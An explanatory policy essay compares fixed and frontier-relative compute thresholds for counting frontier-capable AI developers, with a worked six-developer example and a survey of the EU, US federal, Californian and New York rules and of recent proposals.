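# Absolute and frontier-relative definitions of a frontier-capable AI developer

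## What a frontier-capable developer is and why the number matters

A frontier-capable AI developer is an organisation able to train a model at or near the leading edge of the field. The number of such organisations matters for any international limit on AI, because the agreement has to include each of them. Two definitions are common. An absolute definition includes every developer that has trained a model with at least a fixed amount of computation, such as 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier-relative definition includes developers within, say, a factor of ten of whoever leads at the time. For the same companies, the absolute count can rise every year while the relative count hardly changes.

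### Training compute and the largest run

Training a modern AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its output improves, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use to quote speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

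The totals are too long to write out, so people use powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases supply most of the figures in this field, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3×10^23 FLOP. It estimates 2×10^25 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which is nearly two orders of magnitude more. For 2026, *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures, based on Epoch AI's estimates, of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about fifty million times the total for GPT-1 in 2018.

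The largest run is the training run that has used the most compute up to a given date. This record does not last long because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

People use compute as a yardstick because it correlates with capability. A model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, but its performance on real tasks improves less evenly. According to the legal article, early GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, and then their scores jumped. The largest training run also may not produce the best model. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that evaluators did not find it markedly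 better than smaller rivals.

The measurements are rough, too. There is no agreed standard for what to include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, general body of data, and leave out failed experiments and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Many developers do not publish their figures, so outsiders estimate them from hardware, training time or test scores. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, an estimate labeled "Confident" is accurate to within a factor of 3, "Likely" to within 10 and "Speculative" to within 30. A "Likely" estimate can therefore be too high or too low by a factor of 10, which is also the gap that people often use to define closeness to the leader.

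### Why one developer outside an agreement can be enough

Suppose governments agree to stop the training or release of models above some level. A holdout is a frontier-capable developer that stays outside such an agreement. While the holdout keeps its model on its own servers, other parties can still bargain with it or try to cut off its supply of chips. Those options are lost if it releases open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run and that, in practice, nobody can recall.

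Running a model also takes far less compute than training it. Once a developer releases a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, people who could never have paid for the training can therefore use it, and so can the signatories who promised not to build it. If an agreement covers eleven of twelve capable developers and the twelfth publishes its model, the agreement achieves less than eleven-twelfths of its purpose. Each additional developer is one more that might publish, though how fast the danger grows depends on how correlated their decisions are.

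Developers often publish their models' weights. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) catalogued 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which 38 had downloadable weights, although the largest of those 38 used only about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Open-weight models can be close behind closed ones in ability. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. In a controlled test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a widely used web browser for about $1,000 each.

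Even if everyone can download the model, serving hundreds of millions of users takes an enormous number of chips. Someone with the weights and modest hardware can run a few copies. That may be enough for a break-in, but access to chips would still be a barrier to harms that need millions of copies.

### The two counts

Write Cᵢ(t) for the compute of the largest run that developer i has completed by date t, and M(t) for the largest run by anyone up to that date. The two definitions then become two counts:

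Fixed count at t = the number of developers with Cᵢ(t) ≥ T

Relative count at t = the number of developers with Cᵢ(t) ≥ a × M(t)

T is an amount of FLOP that stays fixed until someone amends it, such as the 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. The fraction a lies between 0 and 1. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) calls relative thresholds "frontier-connected" and tries widths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, which correspond to a values of about 0.32, 0.1 and 0.03. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses more than 10% of the largest run.

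A frontier-relative threshold can also be based on rank. Epoch AI's database calls a model "frontier" if it was in the top ten by compute when it was released. This definition works well for tracking growth, but it can't be used to find out how many frontier models there are, because the top ten always has ten places.

An invented example shows how the two counts can diverge. It has six developers, A through F, with A in the lead. The compute used in A's largest training run grows fourfold a year, a little slower than the real trend. B and C match A's compute from one year earlier, D and E match it from two years earlier, and F from three. Compute figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP equals 10.

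| | Years behind A | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 48 | 192 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| D | 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| E | 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| F | 3 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 3 |
| One tenth of A's run | | 1.2 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| **Fixed count (T = 10^26)** | | **1** | **3** | **5** |
| **Relative count (a = 0.1)** | | **3** | **3** | **3** |

The fixed count rises from one to five, or to six in year 4 if F is included. The relative count stays at three throughout (A, B and C). The fixed count is the smaller of the two in year 1, so a fixed line becomes looser than a relative one only as the field advances past it.

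D's year 3 run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP equals the one that made A the world leader in year 1, but A has since done a run sixteen times as large. D can now build what was the best model in the world two years ago, but not today's best. Whether that makes D frontier-capable depends on what the agreement is for. D is frontier-capable if the concern is a particular dangerous ability that A's year 1 model already had, but is still well short if the concern is whatever the newest models can do.

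The flat line in the table follows from the assumptions. When compute grows by a factor g each year, a developer d years behind trains at 1/g^d of the leader's scale. If the relative threshold is a fraction a of the leader's compute, the developer meets it as long as d is no more than log(1/a) / log(g). With a threshold of one tenth, the maximum lag is 1.66 years at fourfold annual growth and 1.43 years at the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports. A fixed threshold has no such cut-off, because a developer d years behind crosses it d years after the leader, however large d is, provided its compute keeps growing at the same rate.

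The relative count is flat here because the lags and the growth rate are both constant, and its level depends on the choice of a. With a band of half an OOM, A is the only developer that counts in any of the three years. With a band of one and a half, D and E join A, B and C, and the count is five every year. Slower growth would also raise the count. If everyone's compute only doubled each year, F, still three years behind, would be at an eighth of A's scale and inside the one-OOM line. All six would then count as frontier-capable, although no developer's lag behind A had shortened.

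In late 2026, the absolute and relative thresholds happen to be close together. If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, a tenth of the largest run is nearly 10^26 FLOP, the figure people often use as a fixed threshold. After another year of fivefold growth, the relative threshold would be almost 5×10^26 FLOP. These figures depend on an estimate for a single model. An earlier summary from Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would make today's relative threshold about half as high.

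### What goes into the count

Published figures often count models, but a treaty has to deal with developers. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP up to about mid-2025. They came from twelve developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the models, while Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and NVIDIA had one each. A negotiator would therefore have to persuade twelve parties, even though a regulator examining every model would have 33 to review. The number of models can also double without any change in the number of developers. Counting models also requires a rule for what counts as one model. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

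Both formulas also measure what developers have done, whereas "capable" refers to what they could do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a lab with computing power equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once. By its median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more computing power than that at the end of 2025, and Meta's AI lab had almost exactly that much. A company with such resources may have chosen not to put them into one huge run. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs.

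A developer's ability can also depend on rental contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud providers. A newcomer with enough money might do the same, and an established developer could lose its access.

Kumar and Manning offer a rough ceiling on the number of developers. If the largest training run uses half of all the training compute that goes into a year's released models, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it uses a twentieth, at most twenty can. This calculation assumes one such run per developer and doesn't show whether twenty organisations have the staff or the wish to do it. Lists of released models don't provide a direct count either. Rahman and colleagues wrote that a count of the organisations capable of training large models would be useful but lay outside their project, and that some labs may keep large models secret.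 This gap is awkward for a limit on AI because a developer that has held back so far can still refuse to join after everyone else has signed.

A developer's largest run to date can never shrink, so a company that has crossed a fixed line stays in the count unless somebody removes it, even if it never trains another large model. Inflection, an American start-up, is among Epoch AI's twelve developers with two models at about 10^25 FLOP, and the table does not show which of the twelve are still training at that scale. A relative line removes inactive developers automatically. If the leader's scale grows fourfold a year, a developer that drew level and then stopped would fall below a tenth of that scale in about twenty months. Some of the growth in a fixed count may therefore come from companies that no longer train models at the frontier. It would still be a mistake for a treaty to ignore these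 companies entirely, because they, or whoever buys them, still have the weights and can publish them.

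## The case for a fixed threshold

In the invented example of six developers, supporters of a fixed threshold would count D as frontier-capable in year 3, however far ahead A has moved by then. If A's year 1 model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, D's year 3 model probably can too, and the existence of a more capable model from A does not reduce the harm to people who catch the disease.

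### Dangers that do not fade when the leader moves on

Biological weapons are the clearest case. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of legislative proposals from June 2026, warns that AI released without safeguards could make such weapons substantially easier to develop. A model that can do this stays useful to an attacker for as long as people remain vulnerable to the diseases those weapons spread.

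The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can use the same ability. If they fix the flaws that an older model can find before attackers get access to that model, the leader's progress has made the older model less dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) includes society's ability to cope with attacks among the factors that should affect where a threshold is set. A fixed threshold can therefore loosen over time, but only because defences have improved, not merely because one developer is far behind another.

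The argument from danger concerns a fixed level of capability, but the laws based on it fix an amount of compute. As training methods improve, reaching the same capability takes less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take 2.5×10^25 in 2026, and a threshold still at 10^26 would miss it. The argument therefore implies a compute threshold that falls over time.

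*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, traces how the definition changed in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Naming the year fixes the required level of ability, so it doesn't change when training methods improve or the leading developer grows. This performance test is therefore a purer fixed threshold than any of the compute figures now in law.

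The clause would have been hard to apply because a developer would have had to predict its model's test scores before training and then compare them with those of a 2024 model that might not exist. Legislators dropped the clause after critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation.

### What a developer can know before training

A developer can work out from its own plans whether a training run will cross a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its quoted speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 such chips running for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, since chips rarely work at full speed. Still, a company renting thousands of chips knows roughly where it will fall relative to the threshold months before it has a model to test.

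A frontier-relative threshold gives developers less warning of whether a model will count as frontier. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run, and a developer plans a run of 8×10^25 FLOP in January, when the largest stands at 5×10^26. The threshold is then 5×10^25, so the planned model would count. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold will reach about 1.1×10^26 by July, and the finished model will no longer count. The developer can't be sure of this in January because it depends on what rivals do, and rivals often keep their figures secret. With a fixed threshold, the developer would know in January that the run would count if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP but not if it were 10^26. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty of a relative threshold by publishing a new figure once a year, but it would still have to estimate the size of any secret runs.

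Outsiders can check compute, too. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud provider can verify how much computing a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. They also consider the measure fairly hard to cheat, since a developer that cuts its training compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Early checks are particularly valuable for an international agreement, because inspectors can't test a model until it has been trained, and by then somebody may already have copied or published it.

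Some laws use this early warning. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. California's current law, SB 53, counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" enough compute. The law therefore covers a company whose run is still in progress, but not one that has the chips for such a run and hasn't started it.

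Training done after pre-training makes it harder to predict whether a model will cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler would leave this later training out of the total. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Other companies also often fine-tune a model, and do so repeatedly. But improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a total that excludes them can greatly understate what the model can do. California, like the EU, includes later training in its total. A model that finishes pre-training just below the threshold can therefore cross it afterwards, and a developer planning a run of 9×10^25 FLOP cannot be confident of staying below 10^26.

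### A first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some very large models may be harmless and some small ones may be dangerous. Under their proposal, a developer that crosses the compute threshold must notify the regulator and test its model. The test results, not the amount of compute, then determine which safeguards are needed. The regulator may impose precautions based on compute alone, provided it can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

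Proponents favor compute largely because the alternatives can't be measured early enough. Capability tests and risk estimates are closer to what regulators care about, but they are much harder to carry out and require a trained model. The number of users is unknown until release. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cautions that because compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, a definition based on compute can easily stop serving its purpose, particularly once companies start managing their figures to suit it.

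The harm from including a harmless model by mistake depends on what happens to a developer that crosses the line. If the developer has to fill in forms and run some tests, the mistake does fairly little harm. In a treaty that prohibits training above the line, the same mistake prevents a harmless and possibly very useful model from existing. Heim and Koessler's argument doesn't extend to such a treaty, since they reject compute as the sole basis for deciding which restrictions apply. It does apply to counting possible holdouts. Negotiators deciding whom to invite would do better with a list that is slightly too long, because they can examine each name on it, than with one that omits a developer they needed.

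### The fixed lines in law

Governments have settled on two figures, 10^25 and 10^26.

| Measure | Compute line | Further test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 or more | Unpublished weights only | The Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 |
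| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU's line is the lowest and the least rigid. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act defines that term elsewhere, relative to the frontier. A provider whose model is above the line can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using seven criteria that include its size, test results and number of users.

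The American figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The order used this figure as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition and began updating it regularly, but Trump revoked the order before that happened. The same number appeared in SB 1047, in the state laws that followed and in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on advanced chips and model weights that lasted a few months. The framework restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations but exempted published weights, even though publishing weights is the kind of release that would do most to undermine an international limit.

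California's SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's original 2025 text instead set a threshold of $100 million spent on training compute, but the amended law follows California's revenue test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact a frontier law, also built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53.

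A revenue test is a sensible way to protect small companies from legal costs, but it would be a poor way to identify holdouts. A government laboratory, a non-profit or an investor-funded start-up could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and publish it while earning almost nothing. The harm from misuse of a model does not depend on its developer's revenue the year before.

### More developers every year, and the reply that the line can move

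One objection to a fixed threshold is that it covers more developers each year. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, and is about a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. A regulator that intended to oversee a few leading companies could end up spending much of its time on ordinary ones.

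Supporters reply that governments can revise the threshold. They can, but they might raise it for two different reasons. The first is evidence that models at the old level have turned out to be fairly harmless. Heim and Koessler accept this reason, and it is consistent with the argument from danger. The second is that the list of developers has become too long and expensive to supervise. Heim and Koessler accept this too, and it is reasonable for a regulator with a limited budget, but it has nothing to do with whether the models are dangerous. If thirty developers can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, raising the threshold until only five remain on the list leaves the other twenty-five just as able to build one.

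Better training methods, meanwhile, are a reason to lower the threshold, since they allow developers to train more capable models with less compute. Heim and Koessler conclude that the direction in which a threshold should move isn't obvious. The final version of SB 1047 shows how easily a revision rule can set that direction without debate. Legislators replaced the clause about 2024-level performance, which would have covered more models over time, with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. At first the change made no difference, because a run above 10^26 operations already cost more than that. As computing gets cheaper, however, the same $100 million buys a larger run, so the cost requirement would have exempted more models over time. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halved, a developer would need to use more than 2×10^26 to be covered.

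The EU has the stronger power of revision. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". It can do so by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council object, normally within three months. This is far quicker than passing a new law. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, whereas more efficient hardware allows smaller companies to reach it, which is a reason to raise it. If "the state of the art" means the best models of the day, the Commission could use this power to turn the fixed threshold into a frontier-relative one.

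So far, the difficulty has been getting the Commission to use this power. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one, although its rules for general-purpose models were due to become enforceable that August. Hesitating is reasonable because companies want to know what the law will require of them. But predictability is also one of the main arguments for a fixed threshold, and developers would lose much of it if the Commission revised the number every year to keep pace with the leader. They would in effect face a frontier-relative threshold with a delay. If the Commission revises the number only rarely, the objection about growing lists still applies.

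California's legal process for updating its definitions is slower, but it has a schedule. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that judgment is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are close to the qualities for which Heim and Koessler favour compute, so they favour keeping some kind of fixed compute figure. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to enact. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute figure from 2027, although only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor.

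According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an agency can update a threshold faster and with more technical knowledge than a legislature, but opponents have more grounds for challenging its decision in court. Speed matters because, with fivefold annual growth in the leader's compute, a threshold that starts at a tenth of that compute falls to a fiftieth if a legislature misses one yearly session and to 1/250 if it misses two.

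A separate California review, published in November 2026, focused more on what developers have to do. The state's Government Operations Agency produced it after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which include independent testing throughout training and deployment, a state power to order an emergency shutdown and a power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The state would also set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". If legislators take "all" literally, those standards will need no frontier threshold, fixed or relative, but they will put every small developer under state rules, which the thresholds and revenue tests were meant to prevent.

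### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

The United States has no federal threshold. Anthropic proposed one in its June 2026 framework. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those companies would have to test their models, publish the findings, use independent evaluators and maintain strong security. The government would be able to block or deter dangerous releases.

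A draft bill followed, and *Politico* published a leaked copy in October, according to Hashim (2026), who criticised the bill as too weak in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices, and he agreed that parts of it needed improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

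David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked the draft from the other side. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the opening of an X post in which Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that the rules would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer companies could absorb the cost and might gain an advantage. The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed line.

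If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, the factor of 100 is about right too. At fivefold annual growth, it corresponds to a lag of slightly less than three years. The claim about small firms fits less well with Anthropic's framework, which tests revenue and research spending as well as compute. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt whatever it trained. In practice, the financial tests determine which companies are covered, and the compute threshold determines which of their models the rules apply to. If a bill kept both financial tests, raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP would mostly free large companies from duties on their smaller models. The word "eventually" is the stronger part of Sacks's objection, because the dollar amounts are also fixed, and companies in a fast-growing industry will pass $500 million much as they pass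 10^25 FLOP.

Neither side has produced the evidence needed to set a threshold based on danger. How far a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is behind the leading models doesn't show whether it can do serious harm. Anthropic's summary of its framework doesn't show this either. Its example of a dangerous ability is Claude Mythos Preview, which was at the front of the field when it appeared, and it includes no comparable example from a model near the proposed threshold. Tests of recent models just above 10^25 FLOP would be more useful than either argument. If those models proved harmless, supporters of a fixed threshold would have a good reason to accept a higher number for now.

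On the day of Sacks's second intervention, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlines legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development. Lifland (2026) quotes the principles at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the quoted passages, the duties apply to "all frontier AI companies" and to each "new frontier model", with no figure in FLOP. One principle would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve its successors. This presumably means greater capabilities than earlier models had, which would make the trigger a comparison with other models and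 so closer to a frontier-relative threshold than to the 10^25 FLOP in Anthropic's own framework.

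## The case for a threshold tied to the leading models

Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to a model because it is much more capable than earlier ones. The reasoning behind this kind of trigger is that nobody yet knows what such a model can do. Researchers, hackers and millions of ordinary users have had time to find out what a two-year-old model can do, so another developer that reaches the same level is unlikely to surprise anyone. If a government can examine only a few models closely, supporters of a frontier-relative threshold would have it choose those nearest the frontier.

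### Unfamiliar risks and too few inspectors

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied this reasoning to exports in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau wrote that the risks of theft and diversion "may be most acute at the constantly advancing frontier of AI development". It hoped that slowing the spread of the newest models would allow time to understand each generation and develop safeguards before the weights reached the rest of the world.

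Even the best-known fixed threshold, 10^26 operations, was based partly on a guess about where the frontier would be next. When the Biden administration and California legislators chose it, the most capable models had used 5×10^25 operations or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, so a model above the threshold would have clearly gone beyond what was known. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the threshold as intended to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. The state laws in force still use 10^26.

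American chemicals law offers a precedent for regulating things because they are unfamiliar. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, a company needs a license to make any "new" substance, and a substance is new if it is missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. A similar definition for AI would cover models that regulators don't yet understand and drop each one once they do. Deciding when a model is well enough understood is difficult, so the regulator would probably need a proxy for unfamiliarity, and a model's distance from the leading model could serve as one.

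Supporters also expect society to adapt to abilities that have become common. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives improved defenses against AI as one reason why a model might stop counting as frontier. A relative threshold in effect sets a deadline for those defenses. If the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and that compute grows fivefold each year, a model that matched the leader on release falls below the threshold about 17 months later. Software companies can often fix a known flaw much faster than that, but people would become immune to an engineered pathogen in that time only if somebody developed and distributed a vaccine.

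The most practical argument is that few people are available to evaluate models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has just over 100 technical staff, while two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have roughly 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 employees, respectively. If 100 people did nothing but examine frontier models, they could spend almost seven staff-years on each of 15 models a year, but only half a staff-year on each of 200. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, whereas the number above a fixed threshold keeps growing.

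A moving threshold also puts the cost of compliance on companies that can afford it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if the threshold rises slowly, only a handful of the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would have to comply, and that they could afford the tests because compute tracks cost closely.

These last two arguments work well for a national regulator with a limited budget. They are weaker for a treaty, because a developer that negotiators leave out of it to save time can still publish its model.

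### The 2023 proposal

In Appendix A of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues call frontier AI "a dynamic category" and consider how a law might define it. They want a definition that covers only models with a real chance of being severely dangerous and that a developer can apply before training.

One proposed option is a compute threshold set at a specific number, such as 10^26 FLOP. As algorithms improve, a formula based on new models' test scores could lower the threshold, much as US law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation.

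Another option sets the threshold at the level of the most capable general models that have turned out not to be dangerous. Suppose testers clear a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Every planned model expected to perform worse is then exempt, and if testers later clear a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, the exempt range grows. But if the next model, at 2×10^27, proves able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold stays at the level of the last model that passed. A developer that reaches 2×10^27 three years later is still covered, however far ahead the leading developer is by then.

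This rule is much more careful than a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run. It moves up only when there is evidence of safety, so it loosens for harmless models and behaves like a fixed threshold once a real danger appears. It requires tests that regulators can trust and a way to predict which of two models will be more capable. Anderljung and colleagues admit that this prediction is hard. A model with more compute and data may still be less capable than one that uses a new algorithm, and the details needed to judge this are often trade secrets.

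The paper makes no definite recommendation, and its authors did not all agree. Some preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, perhaps by covering models that use more training compute than any system already deployed. Under that compute test, A would be the only one of the six developers in the invented example to qualify each year.

### The 2026 argument for a dynamic legal definition

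The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 2026, applies the idea to existing laws. By then Illinois had joined California and New York in using 10^26, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would have put the same number into federal law. The Center, a technology policy think tank, objects that the figure has no strong technical basis. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration adopted it in 2023. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers of fairly ordinary models would then have to pay for audits and reports that legislators designed for a few exceptional ones.

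The Center for Data Innovation is also concerned about models that a compute threshold misses. A company can distill a large model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it, and get much of the original's ability for a fraction of the compute. Two models with the same abilities may therefore be subject to different rules.

The think tank proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition in consultation with companies. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address, and the government would update it regularly. The think tank also wants the definition to cover a relatively small number of models. These two aims can conflict. If forty models can help someone cause mass casualties, a definition based on dangerous capabilities has to include all forty, so keeping the list short would mean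 leaving out most of these models. The proposal doesn't specify which aim takes priority.

It also has a drawback that Transformer raises against capability-based definitions in general. To find out which models have a dangerous ability, someone has to run expensive tests on every new model, including those from start-ups that a compute threshold would have exempted. Third Way, another think tank, considers the technically correct definition less pressing than a policy that catches the most worrying capabilities without holding back frontier development. This standard is sensible, but a short list doesn't necessarily meet it.

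### What each design does to the count

The simplest relative threshold is a set distance from the largest training run, the kind Kumar and Manning use. Recalculating it daily would be impractical, so suppose a regulator updates it every three months, starting at 10^26 FLOP in January. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises by about half each quarter, to 1.5×10^26 in April, 2.2×10^26 in July and 3.3×10^26 in October. A model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP would qualify if it came out in February, but an identical one released in May would not. The number of qualifying models stays stable only if other developers keep pace with the leader.

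A threshold based on rank, such as Epoch AI's top ten models by training compute, always covers the same number of models. Another version of Epoch AI's database counts only the top five. Switching between the two rules doubles or halves the list without any change in developers' abilities. Ten models can also come from anywhere between one and ten companies. Ranking developers would make more sense for a treaty, but the cut-off would still be arbitrary. If eleven developers trained equally capable models, a top-ten rule would have to leave one of them out.

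A definition can also measure distance from the leading models in time. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on broad tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly covers any model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Because both definitions depend on performance, a distilled model qualifies if it performs well enough. The number of models covered depends on the pace of progress. If progress slows, last year's best model is nearly as good as today's, so few models qualify. Faster progress widens that gap and lets more models qualify. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of audit for everyone inside the one-year band and a deeper one for the companies closest to the front, so duties decrease with distance instead of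 ending at a single cutoff.

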